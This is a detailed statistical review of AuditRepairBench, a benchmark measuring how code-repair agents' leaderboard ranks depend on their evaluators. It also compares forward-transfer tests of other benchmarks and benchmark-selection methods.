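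Hu and colleagues also tested how much the leaderboard depends on these thresholds. It barely changed when they lowered the upper threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 (tau 0.97) or 0.80 (0.95). But when they raised it to 0.95 and lowered the other threshold to 0.05, tau fell to 0.79 and a different system came first. Lowering the second threshold alone gave a tau of 0.98, so raising the upper one probably caused the change. Hu and colleagues describe the 0.95 setting as deliberately broken and conclude that their choice sits on a stable plateau. An increase of 0.05 isn't extreme, though, and the results suggest that the leaderboard is sensitive to small increases in the upper threshold.

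Hu and colleagues average the cell results for each system, giving each slice of the data equal weight, then publish a range of possible ranks for every system. Their earlier 95% ranges were too narrow and contained the right rank only 81% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the screening methods, random seeds and thresholds widened the average range from 2.1 to 3.4 places and raised coverage to 95%.

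The flip score is meant to indicate which systems will change rank when the evaluator changes, and rank displacement measures how far they move. A system ranked *r*₁ under one evaluator and *r*₂ under another has moved |*r*₁ − *r*₂| places, or |*r*₁ − *r*₂|/(*n* − 1) as a fraction of the furthest a system can move in a list of *n*. A drop from 3rd to 7th among 21 systems is four places, or 4/20 = 0.2. Hu and colleagues use the fraction when they test predictions (the average is 0.173) but count places when they report the effect of patches, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

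### Tests on cases with known answers

To check the screening, Hu and colleagues needed cases in which they already knew whether a path was blocked. They created 80 through "channel surgery", their term for editing an agent's source code to control whether evaluator signals reach the selector. Other test sets differ more from these cases.

| Test set | Cases | AUROC | Who chose the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
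| Surgically altered agents | 80 | 0.96 | The developers |
| Coupling types left out of the surgery | 180 | 0.88 | The developers, from public code |
| Changes to inputs and outputs only | 160 | 0.84 | The developers |
| Coupling found by separate annotators | 79 | 0.83 | Two groups that the developers selected |

The AUROC of 0.96 is the least independent result. The developers designed the alterations, all 80 cases come from three families of open-source agent, and the neural network was trained on some of these cases. The AUROC is calculated only on cases outside the training data, but those contain the same kinds of alteration.

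The 180 cases cover five types of coupling that the surgery did not include. Results range from 0.91 for selectors that read only the evaluator's written reasons to 0.84 for those that read evaluator output stored earlier in memory, where the signal and the choice are far apart in time. But the developers picked the five types, and at least three (written reasons, reordering scores and stored memory) correspond to something their registered interventions already block, so they were familiar with most of the ideas behind the cases even though the cases were new to the detector.

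The 160 cases extend the test to two families of agent that the surgery didn't cover: agents that explore code autonomously and groups that debate. The true answers for these cases are less certain because no source code was edited. Before the tests, Hu and colleagues promised to withdraw a release if the AUROC on cases with a known mechanism fell below 0.85. The 160 cases alone scored 0.84, but Hu and colleagues applied the threshold to those cases pooled with the surgery cases, and the pooled set scored 0.90.

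The 79 cases are the best evidence. Two groups of annotators, separate from the developers and unaware of how the screening worked, searched for coupling. They found three types that the developers had not planned for. In one, the selector reads a reward that the agent stored after an earlier evaluator call. In another, the evaluator's thresholds restrict which candidates the selector sees. In the third, the selector uses the level of disagreement among the evaluator's verdicts. The frozen detector picked up all three.

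With an AUROC of 0.83, the detector ranks a coupled and an uncoupled case in the wrong order 17% of the time, compared with 4% on the surgery cases, so it separates the two groups but incompletely. Hu and colleagues argue that 79 cases are enough because the result settles once random subsamples reach about 40 cases. That makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't show that the 79 are typical of coupling in general. The developers also selected the two groups.

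Hu and colleagues also tested whether the detector merely flags unstable agents. They made 120 changes that can alter the winner without touching the evaluator's signals, such as reordering the candidates, cutting the context short or slowing down a tool. A naive detector that flags any changed winner raised a false alarm in 79% of these cases. The AuditRepairBench detector raised one in 7%, so it responds to something more specific than instability.

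These tests all concern detecting coupling. Separate tests were needed to determine whether the scores also predict how later systems will move or what happens under outsiders' evaluators.

### Removing the signal

If the screening identifies the right path, blocking that path should make an agent's rank more stable. Hu and colleagues blocked it in six systems and used other remedies on six more, all built from four open-source codebases. The percentages below are calculated from the numbers of ranking places they report.

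| Remedy | Systems | Places moved before | Places moved after | Reduction | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the path that screening identified | 6 | 3.4 to 5.1 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 62–74% | −0.1 to −0.7 |
| Retrain under changed evaluators | 3 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 3.5 to 4.2 | 10–13% | −0.9 to −1.8 |
| Block a random path | 1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7% | −2.4 |
| Follow a human expert's advice | 1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 42% | −0.6 |
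| Block every path | 1 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 44% | −5.1 |

The guided patches took 18 to 41 lines of code and reduced displacement by 64% on average, close to the 62% that Hu and colleagues state. The low end of their stated range, 55%, doesn't match any of the six systems. They also describe the human expert's patch as three times as long as the guided ones, but their own figures are 31 lines for the expert's patch and an average of 27 for the guided patches.

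The comparison with random blocking is the most informative, because it separates the effect of finding the right path from the effect of blocking anything. But it covers only one system, as do the comparisons with the expert and with blocking everything. The remedies were also tested on different systems, so some of the gap may come from differences between the systems. Applying every remedy to the same 12 systems would have been a much stronger test.

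Blocking all evaluator signals stabilised rank less than blocking one did, which is odd if those signals cause the movement. The system with all signals blocked may have been less coupled to begin with, or its selector may have become erratic without them. Its pass rate fell by 5.1 points, which is consistent with the second explanation and with the gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured from a good selector. Evaluator signals can help an agent choose a working patch even when they also tie its rank to one evaluator. Blocking a single path lowered the pass rate by less than a point, perhaps because the selector still had other information.

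The flip score also helps predict when a patch will work. Among cells scoring at least 0.9, patching at least halved the displacement in 91%, and these cells made up 72% of all cells where it did so. At a cut-off of 0.5, the first figure falls to 64% and the second rises to 95%. Two further systems with ambiguous average scores of 0.72 and 0.68 moved 45% and 41% less after patching, about the same improvement as the human expert achieved.

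### The Lite version

Running the full benchmark takes 2,400 hours of A100 GPU time, while AuditRepairBench-Lite takes 22. The Lite version covers 12,000 cells, replays each run four times instead of 20, and uses only the exposure ratio, which doesn't require a trained model. It also replaces the proprietary judges with an open-weight one whose scores correlate with theirs at 0.91, so users don't have to pay for access.

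The Lite leaderboard's ranking correlates with the full one at a tau of 0.88, so about 6% of pairs change order. Its top ten includes eight of the ten systems with the highest displacement, and the other two rank 11th and 13th. Adding the counterfactual method raises tau to 0.93 and the computing time to 38 hours.

A single fixed rule is easier to game, because a developer could reduce the amount of evaluator text that enters the selector but keep the one number that determines its choice. This would improve the Lite score without making the agent less dependent. Hu and colleagues therefore recheck a random 5% of each submission's cells with the counterfactual method. If the two flip scores differ by more than 0.2 in over a fifth of those cells, the submission must go through the full benchmark.

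AuditRepairBench reports that no system in the current pool moves more than three places in the ranking when the neural network replaces the rule, and presents this as evidence that gaming isn't a problem in practice. But nobody built those systems to beat the rule. A better test would be to invite developers to try, and count how many of their agents the random checks catch.

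## AuditRepairBench tested on later systems and outside evaluators

A flip score describes how an agent behaved under the evaluators already in AuditRepairBench. Someone running a leaderboard also needs to know how far the agent would move under an untried evaluator. Hu and colleagues tested whether the score predicts this, using systems they selected after the freeze, other platforms, and scoring methods designed by others. The correlations between the score and later movement ranged from 0.62 to 0.71, but no test covered more than 28 systems, so the true values could be much lower or higher.

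### What the freeze covers

Hu and colleagues registered the four screening methods, the procedure for combining them, the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights for averaging results, and the kinds of change they would test. They may run the frozen procedure on a new system or evaluator but may not refit any of these parts. They also committed to describing their main claims as only "indicative" if the pooled correlation from the external tests fell below 0.60.

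AuditRepairBench doesn't give a date for the freeze. The only date it gives, 15 November 2025, is for the pass rates used to choose the original 60 systems. Without a freeze date, nobody can check that a "later" system came out after the freeze.

The study also changed between drafts. When Hu and colleagues left out each type of agent in turn, the lowest correlation was at first 0.58. They attributed this to having too few plan-execute agents, which write a plan and then carry it out, and increased their number from four to eight. The lowest correlation is now 0.64. They also changed how they defined rank movement. Both changes may be improvements, but a test that researchers have adjusted after a poor result is weaker evidence than a first attempt. It is unclear whether the changes came before or after the published hash.

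The score will keep changing too. Hu and colleagues retrain the classifier that extends human judgements whenever more than 30 new labels come in, and they plan to add at least 200 labelled cells every six months. Each new version of the score therefore needs its own test on later systems.

Half of the cells in the data are hidden, but testing on them is no substitute for testing on new systems. A hash of each cell's identifier decides whether the cell is hidden, so the same systems appear in both halves.

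### What the score has to predict

The target is rank displacement, the number of places a system moves as a fraction of the most it could move. Hu and colleagues measure it within slices of the data, such as one family of tasks, and average the results. If a system falls from 3rd to 7th on one family of tasks and rises from 8th to 4th on another, it has moved four places in each slice, though the two moves may cancel out in the overall ranking.

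In the external tests, the average displacement within a slice was 0.173, but the average change in overall rank was only 0.061. In a list of 28 systems, that would be about 4.7 places within a slice and 1.6 places overall.

The score has a correlation of 0.69 with displacement within slices, but only 0.41 with the change in overall rank. Hu and colleagues call the overall measure "degenerate" and prefer the averaged one, which reveals instability that an overall rank can hide. But most people who consult a leaderboard look at the overall rank, so the score is less useful to them. Both measures also ignore direction, so a high score doesn't indicate whether a system will rise or fall.

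### Results on later systems, other platforms and external evaluators

For each test, Hu and colleagues compared the systems' ranking by flip score with their ranking by displacement. They also report how much better the flip score did than the best method without screening. The "best alternative" column shows the flip score's result minus that gain.

| Test | Systems | Correlation (rho) | Best alternative | Gain |
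|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes within the authors' own protocol | 20 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Two external evaluator families | 20 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Later systems | 12 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Other platforms | 28 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| The three external tests pooled | 28 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The correlation falls as the conditions differ more from the original ones, and Hu and colleagues present this as a steady weakening. That is plausible, but with so few systems, differences of 0.03 to 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

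The three external tests also share systems, so they are not three independent confirmations. Together they have 60 entries, but the pool contains only 28 systems. The external evaluator test and the later-systems test account for 32 of those entries, so at least four systems must be in both.

The "later" systems are those that Hu and colleagues selected after issuing the protocol hash. This is a weaker condition than being released after that point, because an older agent could still be selected. The 12 systems test whether the score works on agents that weren't used to build it, but without release dates they can't show whether it works on a new generation of agents.

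A larger test of later systems gave a correlation of 0.66 on 28 systems. Hu and colleagues describe it as adding eight new systems, although adding eight to the earlier 12 gives only 20. The test used the Lite track, which uses only the exposure ratio, so both the score and the set of systems changed, and the small drop from 0.68 can't be attributed to the extra systems alone.

For the platform test, Hu and colleagues expanded the pool from 14 systems to 28 by adding the repair tracks of two other coding benchmarks, CodeArena and BigCodeBench. The resulting correlation, 0.62, is the lowest of the three external correlations. It is just above the 0.60 minimum, though that minimum applies to the pooled figure.

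AuditRepairBench also groups results by the kind of change involved. The score performed best when the evaluator family changed (0.74), followed by new task families (0.66) and system upgrades (0.63). It performed worst when tools or programming interfaces changed (0.54), where the best alternative reached 0.50. This pattern makes sense for a score that measures dependence on evaluators. The upgrade result comes closest to testing how long a score stays valid, and it suggests that an agent needs a new score after a major update.

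The main figure of 0.69 is inconsistent with the robustness checks, where Hu and colleagues give 0.74 to 0.76 for what they describe as the same pooled test. Since 0.76 is also the result for changes within their own protocol, the checks may have used that easier test.

### How much screening adds

A simple alternative to screening is to measure how much each system moves among the six existing evaluators and assume it will move about as much under a new one. This estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with displacement in the pooled test, at 72% of the cost of full screening. A model trained to predict instability from the agents' execution records reached 0.61. Human annotation of 1,200 cells reached 0.68, almost the same as screening, but took about 700 hours and cost five times as much.

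The gain over the best automated alternative is 0.69 − 0.64 = 0.05, as Hu and colleagues state in their main text. The gain of 0.08 in their results table matches the gap between 0.69 and the weaker alternative's 0.61.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.038 for the smaller gain, meaning that a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if the two methods were equally good. But this is one of three comparisons, and the simplest correction, multiplying by three, raises the p-value to 0.11. A gap of 0.05 is also hard to detect with 28 systems. By the standard large-sample formula, it could reach a p-value of 0.038 only if the correlation between the two methods' scores were roughly 0.98 or more. In that case, the two methods would put the systems in almost the same order.

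Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may not justify such a complex procedure. They argue that its main benefit is showing which signal to block, since the alternatives don't identify it. For someone who only wants to know which ranks are unstable, scoring the agents with several evaluators would work nearly as well.

### Evaluators from outside the template

Two independent teams designed and maintained the external evaluator families in the table above. The teams did not know how the screening worked, but both used AuditRepairBench's template. Such a template could, for example, require every evaluator to return a verdict, a confidence value and written reasons. A score designed around those outputs might work less well with evaluators that lack them.

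Hu and colleagues recognised this problem and added five evaluator configurations that did not use the template:

| Configuration | Systems | Correlation (rho) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20 | 0.63 |
| CodeBERTScore | 20 | 0.65 |
| Multi-aspect | 20 | 0.64 |
| Semantic-similarity hybrid | 20 | 0.66 |
| Execution-trace judge | 20 | 0.64 |
| All five pooled | 20 | 0.65 |

CodeBERTScore measures how closely code resembles a reference solution. The last three configurations have only these short labels, so it is hard to tell how much they differ from the original six evaluators.

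These are community evaluators only in the sense that outsiders designed the scoring methods. Hu and colleagues apparently chose which methods to use and how to set them up. They describe the evaluators as implementations of publicly available frameworks, but name no outside contributors and give no rule for admitting configurations. The acceptance rules they do give are for surgically altered agents. Their choice of methods and settings leaves room for bias, even if unintended. An open call for evaluators, with results for every valid submission, would be a stronger test.

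AuditRepairBench uses SWE-bench's usual pass-rate evaluator as one of the two evaluators in its opening case, so SWE-bench was also familiar. That familiarity gave the score no visible advantage, since SWE-bench has the lowest correlation of the five.

The drop from 0.71 with author-templated evaluators to 0.65 with public ones is too small on 20 systems to establish that the template made prediction easier, though one would expect a drop if it had.

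The five results are also surprisingly similar, differing by at most 0.03. The evaluators' rankings of the systems agree only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.71. If the displacements they produce were related about as loosely, two evaluators' results on the same 20 systems would typically differ by about 0.1. The displacements may be much more alike than the rankings, but Hu and colleagues don't report how alike they are. Either way, five similar results on the same systems should count as much less than five separate tests.

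Outsiders had a clearer role in checking whether others can run the procedure. Three teams repeated parts of it, and Hu and colleagues report about 98% reproducibility for a new entrant's leaderboard result. This is useful, but a procedure can be reproducible and still predict poorly.

### Where prediction weakens

Prediction is worse when the monitoring software can observe less of an agent, as Hu and colleagues found when they divided the systems by hook completeness:

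| Hook completeness | Systems | Correlation (rho) | Advice from Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 12 | 0.74 | Sufficient for operational trust |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 8 | 0.58 | Interpret with caution |
| Below 0.80 | not stated | 0.44 | Indicative only |

The overall trend is believable because the screening also makes more errors on agents it can't observe well. The difference between the first two groups is less certain. With eight systems, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with true values from below zero to above 0.9, so the second group could be just as predictable as the first.

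Leaving out one type of agent at a time gives correlations from 0.64 to 0.72, and leaving out one evaluator family at a time gives 0.61 to 0.73. Hu and colleagues call the evaluator results more stable, but those results have the wider range. The correlation seems to depend at least as much on the choice of evaluators as on the choice of agents.

### How precise the correlations are

Hu and colleagues print the pooled correlation as 0.69 ± 0.05, with the margin representing a 95% confidence interval. A procedure for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time. The margin looks too small for 28 systems, and a standard formula confirms this:

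interval = tanh(artanh(*r*) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3))

Here *r* is the correlation and *n* is the number of systems. The artanh function stretches the scale near 1 so the uncertainty is about equal across the scale, and tanh converts the result back. The artanh of 0.69 is 0.848. The margin is 1.96/√25 = 0.392, so the range on the stretched scale is 0.456 to 1.240. Converting back gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.85.

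This version was designed for ordinary correlations. For Spearman's rho, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives a correction that multiplies the margin by √(1 + *r*²/2). *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* cites earlier studies in which the corrected formula was fairly accurate. The correction widens the interval slightly, to between 0.39 and 0.86. The next table applies it to the other results.

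| Test | Systems | Correlation and printed margin | Interval from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluator families | 20 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| Later systems | 12 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.10 to 0.91 |
| Later systems, Lite | 28 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.84 |
| Other platforms | 28 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| External tests pooled | 28 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.39 to 0.86 |
| Public evaluators pooled | 20 | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.86 |

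All of these intervals exclude zero, so the score seems to have some predictive value, but they also extend well below the 0.60 minimum. The pooled result passed the registered test because that test used only the estimate, even though the data aren't enough to show that the true correlation is above 0.60. The formula also treats systems as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if some of them are related.

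Other studies with few systems report uncertainty on this scale. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares rankings of 15 models and gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a correlation near zero. With an error that size, strong agreement can be distinguished from none, but a correlation of 0.6 can't be distinguished from one of 0.7. Intervals are much narrower when a correlation is close to 1. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text-retrieval models, reports an interval of 0.882 to 0.997 for such a correlation on 19 models. That interval is still slightly wider than the one Hu and colleagues report for a correlation of 0.69.

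The explanation may lie in what they resampled. In bootstrapping, the kind of resampling that Xu and colleagues used on leaderboards, a researcher can redraw the systems, the tasks or both. Redrawing tasks shows how the result might change for the same systems on other tasks. Forward transfer is about how the result might change for other systems, which only redrawing systems can show.

Deutsch and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for automatic scores of text summaries, using three datasets with 16 to 58 summarisation systems. They split the systems and texts in half at random 1,000 times, each time calculating a 95% interval for the correlation from one half and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other half. Even a perfect interval would contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time, because that correlation is also an estimate.

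| Method | How often the interval contained the other half's correlation |
|---|---|
| Redraw texts only | 58–70% |
| Redraw systems only | 76–81% |
| Standard formula | 72–87% |
| Redraw both | 82–98% |

Redrawing only the texts gave intervals that were clearly too narrow for new systems, while the standard formula did reasonably well. Deutsch and colleagues recommend redrawing both the texts and the systems. With that method, the interval for Kendall's tau between the common automatic score ROUGE-2 and human ratings ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on the dataset with 58 systems and from −0.09 to 0.84 on the one with 16. Hu and colleagues report a tau of 0.50 ± 0.05 for 28 systems, an interval less than half as wide as the 58-system one.

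A large number of cells can't make up for a small number of systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares confidence intervals computed from only the human-rated texts with intervals computed from every text in the test set. When the bootstrap resampled systems, using every text narrowed the intervals by only 1% on one dataset and 6% on the other.

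Hu and colleagues state that they redrew the 28 systems 1,000 times, which is hard to reconcile with their margins of ±0.05. More redraws would not narrow the margins, because they only make the estimate of the uncertainty steadier. Reading ±0.05 as one standard error instead of a 95% margin does not explain the discrepancy either, since the standard error for 28 systems would be about 0.10 to 0.12. A 95% margin of ±0.05 would take about 425 systems by the basic formula, or 525 with the correction, which is equivalent to counting each of the 28 systems 15 to 19 times.

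Redrawing cells while keeping the systems fixed could produce margins this small, and Hu and colleagues did redraw cells in their opening case. They may have done the same here and described it wrongly, or they may have treated each system's results in different slices as separate observations. Their description doesn't make clear which. Until someone recalculates the intervals from the individual systems' scores, it is safer to rely on the wider ones.

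AuditRepairBench also resampled whole families of agents, which widened the pooled interval only from 0.64–0.74 to 0.60–0.74. The paper calls the wider interval the honest one. But that interval is still much narrower than the one the formula gives for 28 fully independent systems, and accounting for similarities within families should make it wider than that.

### Using a correlation of 0.65

The pooled external tau of 0.50 means that, in a pair of systems, the one with the higher flip score moves further about 75% of the time, ignoring ties. For the five public evaluators, a rho of 0.65 corresponds to about 73%, assuming roughly bell-shaped data. Because the correlation is uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

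This is good enough to decide which systems to check first. Under the same assumption, if an organiser picks the five highest-scoring of 20 systems, about three of them should be among the five that move furthest, compared with one or two if the organiser picks at random. Hu and colleagues report a similar-sounding measure, a "top-20 recall" of 0.71 in the pooled test, but they don't define it. It can't refer to the top 20 systems, because some of their tests include only 12 or 20.

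The score is much less informative for a single system. Hu and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variance. An organiser guessing a system's displacement rank among 20 systems would typically be off by about 5.8 places without the score and 4.4 with it. When the evaluator changes, an agent may therefore hardly move despite a high score, or move a long way despite a low one.

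An organiser could use the flip score to choose a few agents for closer inspection, then blind each one's selector and see whether its rank becomes more stable. Removing an agent from a leaderboard, or certifying it as independent of its evaluator, would need this direct test of the agent, because the flip score alone is wrong too often.

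## Testing other benchmarks on systems released later

AuditRepairBench's later systems have no published release dates, so they can't show how long its findings last. Other benchmarks have been tested on systems with known release dates. Most of these tests involve language models answering questions rather than agents, but the method is the same. Researchers establish a result using older systems, then check whether it holds for newer ones.

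### A difficulty level that expired

Huang and colleagues tested OpenTWBench's screening before and after the freeze. The screening kept only the 1,696 questions that at least one of seven models got wrong, which could have made the benchmark unfairly hard for those seven. To check this, they left out one model at a time and scored it on the questions that at least one of the other six got wrong.

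| Model left out | Questions kept | Score on all 2,665 | Score on the kept questions | Average of the other six on the kept questions | Score on the published 1,696 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 1,679 | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1,633 | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 1,643 | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,599 | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
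| gpt-oss-120b | 1,622 | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,505 | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

The table has no row for the seventh model, Llama-3.1-405B. Four of the six left-out models scored within three points of the others' average, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the screening has almost no bias against the pool for models of middling ability. But a weaker model should trail the others, and Llama-3.3-70B scored about eight points below the average of the other six on all 2,665 questions. On the kept questions it trailed by just 1.8 points, because only the other models' mistakes had shaped the set.

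Comparing each model's score on the published set with its score on the questions chosen without it gives a clearer measure of the bias. The published set adds the questions that only that model got wrong, which numbered 17 for Mistral-Large and 191 for Llama-3.3-70B. Taking part in the screening therefore lowered Mistral-Large's score by 0.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 6.0. A new model would score roughly one to six points higher than an equally able model from the pool.

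Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the screening. It scored 72.0% on all the questions and 59.0% on the published set. The closest model in the screening pool, gemma-4-31B, scored 73.9% and 59.0%. Huang and colleagues take the tie on the published set as evidence that screening preserved the order of neighbouring models. But gemma-4-31B led by 1.9 points on all the questions and lost that lead on the published set, as would also be expected if screening penalised models in the pool. The margin of error on Qwen's score is more than two points, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

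The results after the freeze were less ambiguous. Of the 108 models on the leaderboard by 14 October, only 29 scored within the pool's range, the difficulty Huang and colleagues had aimed for. Another 57 scored below it, and 22 scored above it, eight of them over 85%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty level lasted about six weeks, although their dates are just over seven weeks apart. Either figure may also reflect a weak pool of models, since all seven were open-weight, while Google's proprietary Gemini models hold the top three places on the leaderboard.

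A benchmark can still be useful after its difficulty level is outdated. If every new model scored 20 points higher than its predecessor, a statement such as "good models score about 60%" would soon be false, but the benchmark could still rank the models correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish a benchmark's calibration lifetime, during which a stated range of scores remains accurate, from its discriminative lifetime, during which its scores can still separate models.

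They argue that OpenTWBench will be able to distinguish between models for a long time because its scores remain widely spread, with 66 points between the best and worst of the models that reliably use the required answer format. However, a wide spread doesn't show that the models are ranked correctly. Their second benchmark, which uses questions from Taiwan's national examinations, provides better evidence, since the two rankings have a correlation of 0.97 across 107 models. Very weak models, and models that ignore the answer format on both tests, probably raise this figure, but the correlation is still 0.89 among the 20 models with the best examination scores.

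A more direct test would be to run the later models on the 969 discarded questions as well, and check whether the full set of 2,665 ranks them in the same order as the retained questions do. Even a benchmark that ranks models well will stop doing so once many of them score near 100%, because too few questions will still separate them.

### Small sets of agent tasks

Researchers also screen benchmark tasks to save money, choosing a few that can stand for the rest. Ndzomga tested such choices on eight agent benchmarks in several ways, including an expanding time window, in which the agents submitted so far determine the tasks for the next agent. The table compares the rank correlations from the time-window test with those from leaving out one agent, or every agent that shares a scaffold. The table covers one fixed rule, which keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. Ndzomga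 chose this range in advance on theoretical grounds, so the winner's curse is less of a concern than for a rule picked because it performed best.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | One agent left out | One scaffold left out | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 39 of 89 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 82 of 165 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.974 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 21 of 50 | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.968 |
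| USACO (programming contests) | 93 of 307 | 0.940 | not available | 0.950 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 28 of 50 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 15 of 45 | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 95 of 300 | 0.939 | 0.909 | 0.930 |

Ndzomga left an eighth benchmark, SciCode, out of the main results because only four of its 65 tasks fell within the range. The rule depends on having enough tasks of medium difficulty, and a benchmark can run out of them as agents improve.

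The time window gives correlations about as high as leaving out a single agent. This is encouraging, but the correlations are partly due to the kept tasks also being part of the full benchmark whose ranking they are meant to predict. On Terminal-Bench, they make up 39 of the 89 tasks. Even if agents' results on different tasks were unrelated and equally variable, the score on the 39 tasks would correlate at about √(39/89), or 0.66, with the full score. Comparing the kept tasks with the other 50 would be a stricter test.

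Terminal-Bench provides the best evidence on new scaffolds. Its agents use 23 scaffolds, 17 of which appeared only after the benchmark's launch. The other benchmarks have two scaffolds each, so leaving one out means choosing tasks using only one scaffold and testing on the other. The same language models can appear on both sides of that split, so it tests new software around a model rather than new models.

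On Online Mind2Web, R² became negative when Ndzomga left out a scaffold, even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. For example, suppose three agents would score 25%, 35% and 45% with the old scaffold, and a new scaffold adds 15 points to each. Predictions based on the old scaffold would rank the agents correctly, so the rank correlation would be 1, but every prediction would be 15 points too low. The squared errors would add up to 675 and the actual scores' squared distances from their average to 200, so R² would be 1 − 675/200, or about −2.4.

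Ndzomga describes such changes with the following equation:

full score = α × (score on the kept tasks) + β + ε

Here α scales the differences between agents, β shifts all their scores by the same amount, and ε is each agent's residual. If α is positive and ε is small, the agents keep the same order whatever the values of α and β. Predicting scores requires the right values of both, which a new scaffold or a new generation of models can change.

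The order can fail when ε is large, for example because a company has tuned its scaffold to its own model. Ndzomga argues that a better scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one, and that scaffolds tuned to one model may be too uncommon to change the overall ranking. The data don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, the ranking is little help in choosing between two agents with similar scores, since a small ε is enough to reverse their order.

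### Predicting new language models

Researchers also use results on a few benchmarks to predict results on many others, which raises the same question on a larger scale. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) tested such predictions with what he calls prospective splits. He divided language models by date and used the older ones to choose five benchmarks and estimate how all the benchmarks' scores are related. He then predicted the newer models' scores on the benchmarks he hadn't chosen. The selection stayed fixed, as it would in a frozen benchmark.

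Smola recommends a selection method called facility location, which is meant to choose a small set of benchmarks so that every other benchmark closely matches one of them, much as a town might place fire stations so that every house is near one. The table shows how well the five benchmarks chosen this way predicted results for new models. As a control, Smola split the same models at random into groups of the same sizes.

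| Collection of results | Old models | New models | R² on new models | R² on random splits | R² using the new models' own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.694 | 0.371 |
| MTEB (text embedding) | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.784 | 0.515 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, split at January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.698 | not stated |
| Epoch AI, split at January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.409 | −0.963 |

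The usual R² makes new models appear easier to predict than randomly chosen ones on three of the four collections, but the last column shows why this is misleading. R² compares a prediction's errors with the errors of guessing an average, and the usual version here takes that average from the old models.

Suppose the old models average 50 on some benchmark, three new models score 80, 82 and 84, and the method predicts 82 for all three. Its squared errors add up to 8, compared with 3,080 for guessing 50 each time, so its R² against that baseline is 0.997. But measured against the new models' own average of 82, its R² is zero, because it predicts the same score for all three and doesn't distinguish them at all.

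Measured this way, the predictions for HELM Lite explain only about a third of the variation among new models, a share that Smola found is 0.31 lower than on the random splits. For Epoch AI's collection, where new models score far above old ones, the method does worse than guessing the new models' average score. It predicted that the new models would be better, but did not predict which of them would be best at what. A test on later systems should therefore report how well it separates them from one another as well as from their predecessors.

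The prospective splits also revealed a weakness in choosing benchmarks by mutual information that did not show up in ordinary cross-validation. This method picks the benchmarks whose scores are most informative about scores on the remaining ones. In cross-validation on HELM Lite, it matched facility location, with an R² of 0.720 against 0.719, but on the new models its R² was 0.509 against 0.718. On MTEB, the gap between the two methods grew from 0.012 in cross-validation to 0.277 on the new models.

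Some of this may have other causes. The prospective test on HELM Lite had only 30 models to learn from, compared with about 80 in cross-validation. Smola also scores each method only on new models that have taken at least one of its chosen benchmarks, so two methods may be scored on different models. This matters most in Epoch AI's collection. With a split at July 2024, facility location scored 0.882 and a close rival, explained variance, scored 0.286, but the first result covers 65 new models and the second only 12. With a split at January 2026, explained variance scored 0.719 and facility location 0.441. Each collection and date gives only one split, and Smola does not settle how quickly a selection becomes outdated.

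In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested new models one at a time. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, then built BenchPress, a method that fills in missing scores. It starts from the model's and the benchmark's average levels and adds a correction calculated from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

The test on new models covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November, each with at least 21 published scores. The period and the minimum number of scores were chosen before any errors were examined. Predictions for each model's scores used only the 23 to 59 models released before it and a few of its own scores, chosen at random. The table gives the median error in points for the whole group and for the models with the fewest and the most scores.

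| Scores revealed | Median of the 27 models | Grok 3 Beta (21 scores) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

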